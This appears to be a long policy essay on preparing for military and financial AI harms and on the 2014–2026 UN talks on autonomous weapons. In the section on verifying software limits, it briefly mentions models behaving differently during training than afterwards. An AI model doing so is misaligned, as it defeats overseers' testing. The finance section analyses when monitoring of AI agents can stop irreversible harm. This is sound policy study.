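In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk "endurable" if the people affected could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would destroy or permanently cripple them. A recession is endurable, while death is terminal for one person and genocide is terminal for a people. An existential risk is terminal for humanity, because either everyone dies or humanity permanently loses most of its potential.

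Bostrom argued that trial and error, which he described as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, is "unworkable" for existential risks because there is no second attempt. People would have to foresee the threat and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting in advance. He expected them to do too little, partly because their institutions and instincts developed in response to wars, epidemics and accidents that most people survived. Each country also has a reason to leave the job to others, since it would pay the whole cost of reducing an existential risk but share the benefit with everyone else.

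This argument covers only a small part of military AI. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes an engineered virus and a superintelligent system with badly chosen goals, but he counted even a conventional world war as endurable. A guided drone or a stolen database is far less serious than that.

His distinction is still useful on a smaller scale, because a harm can be endurable for an institution and terminal for the people it affects. The Pentagon can learn from Minab, where children died. An organisation that does not bear the worst consequences of its mistakes will probably accept trial and error more readily than the people who do.

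Bostrom also saw that small disasters can inform preparation for large ones. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the probability of a catastrophic one. OpenAI did something similar when it turned the Hugging Face break-in into a test for later models. But Bostrom found no milder precedent for most of the gravest risks.

He was also wary of strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as a fixed rule about who has to prove that a new technology is safe or dangerous. He thought decisions should rest on the best available estimate of the risk, even a subjective one. That leaves the practical problem of deciding how much spending a given estimate justifies.

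### What preparation is worth

Suppose a government is thinking of spending an amount c to prepare for one kind of attack. Six quantities determine what it would lose by waiting and how much preparation would help:

- p is the chance that the danger comes, and h is the harm it does each month.
- L is the number of months the government would take to stop it by reacting.
- I is the irreversible loss, which a later response cannot recover.
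- q is the chance that the preparation fits the danger that actually comes.
- e is the share of the harm that a fitting preparation prevents.

A government that only reacts can expect to lose p × (hL + I). Preparation prevents a fraction q × e of that loss on average, so it is worth its cost when:

q × e × p × (hL + I) > c

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2, h is $50 million a month, L is 6 months and I is $1 billion. If the danger comes, the government loses $300 million while it reacts and another $1 billion that it can never recover. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is $260 million. If q is 0.5 and e is 0.6, preparation prevents 30% of that expected loss, so the government should pay up to $78 million for it. Without the irreversible loss, the limit falls to $18 million.

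The result is sensitive to q, which is hard to estimate because it depends on foreseeing the right danger.

| Chance that the preparation fits (q) | Most worth paying, with the irreversible loss | Most worth paying, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $16 million | $4 million |
| 0.25 | $39 million | $9 million |
| 0.5 | $78 million | $18 million |
| 0.9 | $140 million | $32 million |

If preparation costs $30 million, the government needs a q of at least about 0.19 to justify it when the loss would be irreversible, and about 0.83 when it would not. Recent forecasts of AI dangers have not been good enough to support a q of 0.83. But forecasts that are usually wrong about the details can still justify preparing for irreversible harm.

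The government could also spend its money on reacting faster. Cutting L from six months to two would save 0.2 × $50 million × 4 = $40 million on average. It would help against any attack, because responders would not have to guess in advance which one was coming. Reacting faster is worth more than twice as much as preparing ($40 million against $18 million) if there is no irreversible loss, but preparing is worth nearly twice as much as reacting faster if there is one. In that case, doing both would save $106 million, a little less than the sum of the separate savings, because preparing would prevent some of the harm that a faster response would limit.

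Nobody can measure p for an attack that has never happened, so the formula is more useful for working out how high p would have to be to justify the spending. With q at 0.5, spending $30 million makes sense only if p is above about 8%. Two officials who disagree about the spending can then argue about whether 8% is plausible.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies rely too much on anticipation. He usually preferred resilience, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and come back better prepared, but accepted that governments should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

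His first reason was ignorance, which in the formula means q is small. A government that spends its money on the dangers it expects has less left for those it doesn't. Spare money, skilled people and adaptable equipment are useful against many dangers, including ones nobody predicted.

Aaron Wildavsky also thought that people become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A regulator who requires proof of safety before any trial prevents some accidents but also stops people from finding safer methods. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, he observed that most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error, and that rules imposing today's "safest" practice can block the next improvement.

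Precaution can also replace a known risk with a less familiar one. Wildavsky's example was that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead manufacturers to switch to a less well understood substitute. Similarly, if an AI developer's filters block too many legitimate questions, some users may move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

Finally, safety rules use money that would otherwise protect people in different ways. Richer people can afford better food, safer homes and more medical care. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary from a free-market think tank, describes Wildavsky's minimum test for a safety rule, which is that it must save more people than it kills. A hospital that spends its whole security budget on a remote AI threat may have too little left for backups, which would also help against ordinary criminals.

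After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident did not refute his claim that refusing all risk is the greatest risk. He thought it showed that mistakes are a normal part of life.

Much of this is persuasive for harms that people can recover from, but Wildavsky had already described the exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" and could react to the rest. Bostrom would agree. The remaining disagreement is about how many AI dangers people could not recover from, and neither Wildavsky's general argument nor Bostrom's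 can settle it.

Resilience also takes preparation. A hospital can restore its files after an attack only if it backed them up beforehand, and it can run on paper for a week only if staff have practised. These general measures have a higher q than a specialised defence but usually a lower e. In the example, a general measure with a q of 0.9 and an e of 0.3 is worth $70 million, almost as much as the specialised defence. If q for the specialised defence fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the general measure would be worth more.

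The drawback of resilience is that its value is hard to demonstrate. Longstaff (2018), in *Implementation and Measurement of Strategies for the Unpredictable*, considers resilience most useful against risks that people can neither prevent nor predict, and therefore doubts that anyone can measure it. A security manager can report how many flaws the team fixed last year but would find it harder to show what a spare generator or an underused response team was worth, so these are easy to cut when budgets shrink.

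### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), pointed out that a new technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee. Years later the effects are clear, but by then people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Sceptics of regulation cite the first half of this dilemma, that a rule written early is likely to target the wrong problem. The second half, that control is harder by the time the effects are known, is an equally strong argument against waiting. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because the developer has complete control the day before publication and almost none the day after, so it can do little about any effects discovered later.

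Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and looking for mistakes early. For an AI developer, this would mean selling access to a new model through its own servers for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights. An army could buy a targeting system under a short contract, keep staff who can do the work without it, and expand the system's use only after comparing its results with theirs.

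This approach doesn't work for irreversible steps, and it is harder when competitors don't wait. If a developer holds back for six months, a rival may publish something similar in the third month. The delay still gives defenders two or three more months, which helps if they use the time.

### False alarms, shared tools and alarmed rivals

If a danger has a 20% chance of occurring, four out of five preparations are for attacks that never happen, but preparing can still be worthwhile. A government that prepared for ten such dangers at $50 million each would spend $500 million and, on the earlier figures, save $780 million on average, though in most years it would see no benefit from the spending.

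False alarms also harm people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a filter on biology questions costs the developer $30 million and blocks legitimate research worth $60 million. The total cost is $90 million, more than the $78 million that the preparation is worth. Repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe the next warning, which might be correct.

A partial answer is to prepare in stages. The government could spend $10 million now on a plan and tests, and commit the other $40 million only if a warning sign appears, such as a model passing a capability threshold. If a sign appears 30% of the time, including some false alarms, the average cost falls from $50 million to $22 million. This works only if the sign comes early enough to complete the preparations.

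Some preparations, such as programs that find flaws, also help attackers, and research into a danger can teach people how to cause it. Bostrom cites Australian scientists who were developing a contraceptive for mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The team soon published the work.

The formula can include this effect. If preparing for the attack in the example raised its probability from 20% to 22%, the benefit would fall from $78 million to about $60 million. If it raised the probability to about 29%, the benefit would disappear, even if the preparation cost nothing. Defenders can reduce the problem by choosing measures that are useless to an attacker, such as backups, and by restricting access to the rest. No measure fully solves the problem for flaw-finding tools, because attackers can also learn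 from the fixes.

Preparing for the worst can also alarm a rival state, a problem known as the security dilemma. Bostrom noted that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway, so foreseeing a danger does not guarantee that governments will cooperate to avoid it. Governments can limit the alarm by starting with preparations that threaten nobody, such as repairing their own networks, training reviewers and updating no-strike lists. For tools that also work as weapons, a government has to weigh the protection it gains against the reaction it provokes.

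### A model of attackers and defenders in finance

These comparisons assume a fixed probability of attack. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, instead model an attacker who responds to the defence. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

In one hypothetical case, many financial firms use AI agents that run on the same underlying model. These agents are programs that can act as well as answer questions. The defender designs the system first, and the attacker studies the design before choosing the most rewarding attack. Some of the possible harm is reversible, such as a temporary outage, and the rest is irreversible, such as a settled payment. The defender can spend money on detection, which means monitoring the agents and responding, or on prevention, which means removing an agent's ability to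 take dangerous actions.

The main result is that only prevention reduces the irreversible part. If irreversible disasters occur at an average rate Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

1 − e^(−ΛT), where e is about 2.718

If an event occurs at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one over five years is about 39%. More monitors or quicker responses don't change that chance, but prevention that halves the rate lowers it to about 22%.

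Nagaraj and Lee's result follows almost directly from the assumption that monitors cannot intercept an irreversible action, because it is complete as soon as it begins. Many real actions can be intercepted. A bank, for example, can hold a large transfer for a day while someone checks it. Nagaraj and Lee would count a compulsory check before settlement as prevention, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Designers can still use the result by putting the delay before the step that nobody can undo, since an alarm afterwards is too late.

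In the model, prevention also discourages attackers because it leaves them less to gain, so removing half of the dangerous ability cuts the rate of disasters to a quarter.

Detection leads an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to move it away from the places the defender watches. In one example, going from no detection to heavy detection raises the share of effort aimed at irreversible harm from 14% to over 99%, and raises irreversible harm from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection "feeds the tail", meaning the rare worst cases. But their formulas also imply that total harm falls in this example, from about 1.08 to 0.40, if reversible and irreversible harm count equally. Heavy detection is a bad choice here only if irreversible harm matters much more than reversible harm, which it often does.

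They also work out how to divide a fixed budget. With the paper's illustrative settings, the best division depends on the attacker's capability as follows:

| Attacker's capability (model's units) | Best share for detection | Best share for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |
| 2.5 or more | 0% | 100% |

A firm can't look up the value for its own attacker, so the table is useful only for showing the direction of the trend. The shift towards prevention depends far more on the assumption that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm than on attackers moving their effort in response to detection. If detection diverted no attackers, prevention would take the whole budget at about 3.7 instead of 2.5.

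Removing an ability is also a one-time expense, while detection has to keep improving as attackers do. In the model, the total cost of keeping up is this year's cost divided by (r − g), where r is the rate at which the firm discounts future costs and g is the growth rate of the attacker's capability. With r at 10%, detection that costs $1 million a year adds up to $10 million if attackers never improve, $20 million if they improve by 5% a year and $100 million if they improve by 9%. If they improve faster than r, the total has no limit. The calculation assumes that the price of detection stays constant, but defenders' AI is also getting cheaper and better. Prevention can also become less effective, because more capable attackers find dangerous abilities that the designers did not know they had left in place.

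Nagaraj and Lee's argument about past incidents applies most directly to reactive defence. Most attackers want money, and they tend to choose poorly defended targets away from the shared system. A few want to cause as much damage as possible and would attack the shared system itself. A defender who learns only from past attacks mostly learns about the first group. If one attack in 25 were of the worst kind, there would be about a two-in-three chance that a defender who had seen ten attacks had never seen one of these. Reactive defence could therefore work well for years against the common attacks and still leave the firm unprepared for the most damaging kind.

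Left to themselves, the firms also prevent too little, since each ignores the harm that spreads to others. In a simulation of 200 connected firms, requiring each to meet the socially best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%. Bostrom makes a similar point about countries, on a larger scale.

The model assumes a defender whose design is public and one rational attacker whose effort is fixed, so good detection never makes the attacker give up, whereas real criminals sometimes do. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers for illustration and ask readers to treat them as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". The model is therefore a reason to look for irreversible steps and protect them first, but not evidence about how much a particular bank or army should spend.

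### Choosing between the two

| Condition | Favours anticipation | Favours reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Victims cannot recover | Victims can recover, or someone can compensate them |
| Speed | Harm is complete before anyone can respond | A response can stop most of the harm |
| Foresight | Someone can describe the danger well enough to prepare | Nobody knows what form it will take |
| Control | The developer loses control after release | The developer can change or withdraw the system |
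| Side effects | Preparation gives little help to attackers or alarm to rivals | Preparation gives a lot of either |

According to Nagaraj and Lee, monitoring can prevent a harm only if detecting a problem and responding to it take less time in total than the system takes to get out of control. In their example of an AI agent that writes code, detection takes about 46 seconds, the response half a second and loss of control 100 seconds, so monitoring works. If loss of control took 30 seconds, the firm would have to limit in advance what the agent could do.

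The conditions often favor different approaches. A fraud campaign that uses a chatbot is fast and hard to foresee in detail, but banks can refund much of the money and the developer keeps control of the model, so reaction is reasonable. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into networks is irreversible, and testers can describe the danger beforehand, so the developer should do most of the work of preventing misuse before release.

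The hardest danger to prepare for is one that is irreversible and that nobody can describe in advance. A specialised defence is unlikely to fit it, and reaction would come too late. The best protection available is to make reversible decisions and take general measures, such as releasing a model in stages or keeping essential services able to run without it, though nobody can know how well this protection works until something happens.

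Most organisations need both anticipation and reaction. Lodge (2009), writing about how governments manage risk, gives the example of natural disasters, where officials have to decide how strong the defences should be and how to deal with the aftermath. An electricity company could apply this to AI-assisted attacks. It would first make it impossible to shut down every substation with a single remote command, because a long blackout can kill people. It would monitor its office network and deal with ordinary break-ins as they happen. It would also train engineers to run substations by hand, which would help against an attack that nobody had predicted.

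Anticipation and reaction also improve each other. A rehearsed plan shortens the response to an attack, which lowers L, and from every attack it investigates the company learns more about what to prepare for, which raises q. The company would get this benefit only if somebody had the job of updating the plan after each incident.

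## International rules on military AI

A government that gives up a useful weapon wants its rivals to give it up too. Two treaties from the 1990s are the usual precedents for rules on autonomous weapons. One banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and the other banned anti-personnel mines after they had killed and maimed people for decades.

### Blinding lasers and mines

In the early 1990s American and Chinese engineers were working on portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland had called for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought in eye doctors to explain what sudden blindness does to people. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, adopted a protocol against using or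 transferring lasers specifically designed to blind permanently.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on lasers designed to blind people. They could keep the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these blinded someone by accident. The Pentagon had dropped its objections weeks before the ban was adopted, probably in part because cheap lasers could also have blinded American pilots. No army has since used blinding lasers on any scale, though armies had not wanted them very badly before the ban.

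Armies wanted landmines, but in the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that the mines killed or injured about 24,000 people a year, many of them civilians. In May 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on tighter restrictions, so in October Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban within 14 months. Those governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions that the United States wanted. By then survivors and campaigners had made the harm widely known.

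| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the ban | Hardly any | Tens of millions laid |
| Military value | Small | Considerable |
| How states decided | Consensus | Willing states, with voting allowed |
| United States, Russia, China and India | All joined | None joined |

Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives are now around 6,000 a year. That figure is not strictly comparable with the old estimate, but casualties have probably fallen. The ban has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) left between December 2025 and February 2026.

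Autonomous weapons are closer to mines than to blinding lasers in military value, so they are harder to ban in advance. A mine is itself a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it. Governments could still copy the laser protocol's narrow scope, for example by banning only autonomous weapons that target people and allowing interceptor drones.

### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2018, 26 of the 88 participating states wanted a ban, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. In 2019, the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for them.

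At the 2021 Review Conference, 68 states wanted a legal instrument, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. The members then sent the subject back to the experts but did not ask for anything specific until 2023, when they requested a set of "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over the next three years. Progress elsewhere in the convention was poor. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, recorded that the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

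The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a question that had long divided the group. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), applies the usual definition to a combination of weapons and other technology, so the definition could cover more than a single drone. The agreed elements also restrict weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, require human judgement and control to ensure compliance, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

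American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and removed a requirement that people review certain targets identified by AI before an attack, according to the Washington Post's account in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

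Losing the clause on predictability matters most for civilians. In a paper on the August draft, the ICRC (2026) argued that this clause, together with a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, so the deletion was not total. Without traceability, however, investigators may be unable to establish whether a user understood them.

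The elements also cover only autonomous weapons, so a decision-support system like Lavender falls outside them. The deleted review clause might have helped with such systems, though Minab showed that a review depends on accurate records.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russian procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the members never carried out their regular review of the existing protocols.

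Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for a compromise. The United States still resisted binding rules and asked for five more years of work. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions took about that long, though the states negotiating it had already decided they wanted a ban.

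Early on 21 November the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to produce an instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members chose a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The weaker verb hardly affects the drafting, but it lets opponents take part without conceding that there will be a treaty. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since the experts also work by consensus, one state could block a binding instrument again in 2028.

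The number of supporting states depends on what is counted. In September, 76 states backed negotiations. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but they do not necessarily all want a ban, because an instrument need not be binding. During the November conference, campaigners counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

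The next table gives the main positions, mostly from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting.

| State | What it wanted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of control |
| United States | Several more years of expert work | Experts still disagree about how existing law applies and when to review modified weapons |
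| India | More deliberation | Technology is changing quickly, and rules should not hold back legitimate research |
| Turkey | No treaty | The text should not create new legal standards |
| China | A next step that everyone accepts | Rules should keep developing with technology |
| France | A negotiating mandate, or less if necessary | Any mandate needs consensus |
| Austria | Immediate negotiations | More discussion will not settle the remaining disputes |

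The positions of France and Germany seem more mixed than The Guardian suggested when it listed them among the opponents of a binding law. France told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. The German foreign ministry was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out something weaker, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. China's position is also less clear than it looks. Its earlier proposals would have banned only systems that nobody can stop and that evolve on their own, a definition so narrow that few real drones would qualify.

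### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty point out that commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. American officials have also cited precision as a benefit. In 2021 they preferred a non-binding text clarifying what the law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Such a text is quicker to revise if the technology changes.

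Campaigners reply that existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon, so each army will decide for itself. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest.

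Campaigners are right that there is a gap in the rules. At the experts' last meeting, Turkey accepted the words "control" and "human judgment" but put on record that they do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a UN transcript. Austria told the preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control. Both countries joined the consensus on the same text. The law already forbids a commander to release a drone whose effects nobody can predict, so a treaty would add most in less obvious cases, where two careful armies might disagree about what is allowed.

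The case for waiting until the technology settles is weaker than it was in 2014. Both sides in the war in Ukraine are testing drones that may be able to choose targets, so states have lost much of the chance to agree on rules before such weapons exist, though they can still do so before the weapons are common. Ukraine, which depends heavily on guided drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua.

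States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did with mines and cluster munitions, or start negotiations through the UN General Assembly. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that diplomats warned that year that a ban would be of little use if it bound only states that make no autonomous weapons. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but opposes moving the talks out of the CCW. The mine treaty suggests that a ban without the major powers can still reduce casualties and make a weapon disreputable. It also shows that members may leave quickly when a neighbour that never joined starts a war.

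### Declarations and summits

Governments that will not sign a treaty on military AI may still accept non-binding principles. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. Endorsing states say they will test military AI throughout its life, keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and train users to resist automation bias.

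The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader than the Geneva talks. But Minab raises doubts about its effect. Some Centcom staff reportedly relied too much on Maven, three years after their government had promised to train people to avoid that mistake.

A series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has produced similar texts. The Netherlands hosted the first one in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, but not China, backed a "blueprint for action" that included a line on human control of nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

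Support in the UN General Assembly has held up better. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly urged the CCW's members to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". These resolutions are not binding. They are mainly useful for showing how isolated the opponents are and for providing a majority that could start talks elsewhere.

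### American policy and the talks with China

The Pentagon has its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own must undergo realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this senior review, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

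The directive requires officials to think before they field such a weapon, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the update by late September. The word "appropriate" also gives the officials who apply the directive a lot of discretion.

In a narrower agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is worth having because neither government loses anything by keeping it and a mistake could be irreversible. But the statement has no inspection procedure and does not cover the information used to make the decision. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. If software had filtered the warning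 and recommended a response, a person could still have made the final decision but might have had less reason to doubt the warning.

The two governments reached a broader agreement on AI in September 2026. It provides for a channel for reporting AI incidents and for regular talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and other outlets. The American delegation in Geneva said in November that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at that month's Asia-Pacific summit. Neither government has announced any limit on weapons as a result. A working incident channel would still help if, for example, a software fault caused a Chinese drone to attack an American ship, by giving each side a quick way to explain itself.

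### Why software is hard to inspect

Suppose two states agree that a person must approve every drone strike. An inspector visits a depot and examines a drone that waits for approval before striking. After the inspector leaves, a technician installs an update that removes this step from every drone in the depot without changing anything on the outside.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles were. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. No comparable measurement reveals what a neural network will do. Researchers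 can examine a network's internal workings, but not well enough to convince a suspicious rival. Some models have also behaved differently during training than afterwards, so passing a test is not conclusive.

Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, largely because so many companies and laboratories do work with both peaceful and military uses. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme for about two decades. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either but has held up, perhaps because few armies wanted to cheat. Armies would be more tempted to cheat on a limit for autonomous weapons, and the cheating would be harder to notice than the use of blinding lasers, which leaves soldiers with eye injuries.

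Some limits are easier to check than others.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, range and explosive load of drones | Depots, factories and test flights | Hide some, or build more later |
| Human approval of each strike | Tamper-resistant logs of disputed strikes | Forge the logs, or use drones that keep none |
| Large training runs for military AI | Chips and electricity use in data centres | Train small models, or use civilian data centres |
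| No supply to armed groups | Serial numbers on captured drones | Remove the numbers |

Fujimoto and Benz favour monitoring computing power because inspectors can measure it, and they suggest testing whether it tracks danger more closely in military AI than elsewhere. It probably does not for targeting drones. Suppose a small detector needs 10 billion operations to examine a picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 100 times each, takes 3 × 10^17 operations, which one graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second could finish in about 50 minutes. The threshold in Biden's order on AI was more than 300 million times higher. A limit on computing power could therefore catch a large model for planning campaigns or breaking into networks, but not the software a drone uses to identify a soldier.

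Approval logs are a better fit for drones. Two states could agree that each weapon's computer will seal a record of who approved a strike and when, and that they will hand over the record if a strike hits a school or a hospital. This would not stop a state determined to cheat, and a drone without a data link might destroy its record when it explodes. But an army could still keep the launch record at the control station, and repeated failures to produce records would be grounds for suspicion.

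### A role for AI researchers

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead the design of arms control. They argue that diplomats do not know which promises about software can be checked, and that most AI researchers know little about treaties. They propose joint work on verification tools, ways for inspectors to examine a system without learning its secrets, and cooperation between hostile states. Their model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

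They accept that it may be too early for a treaty, and see transparency measures as a possible first step, such as two armies telling each other how they test autonomous weapons or inviting observers to an exercise. They also report the main objections to arms control, including that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy and that an agreement cannot remove the conflict behind the weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 even though its limits were far easier to check than any limit on software.

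Better tools for checking compliance would not have changed the result in Geneva, because Russia's stated objection was to new rules themselves, not to the difficulty of checking them. Such tools might matter more to governments that would accept limits if they could be sure others were keeping them. Researchers could start by building an approval log for a commercial drone and paying a red team to try to forge its records. The experts could have the results before they make their recommendation in 2028.
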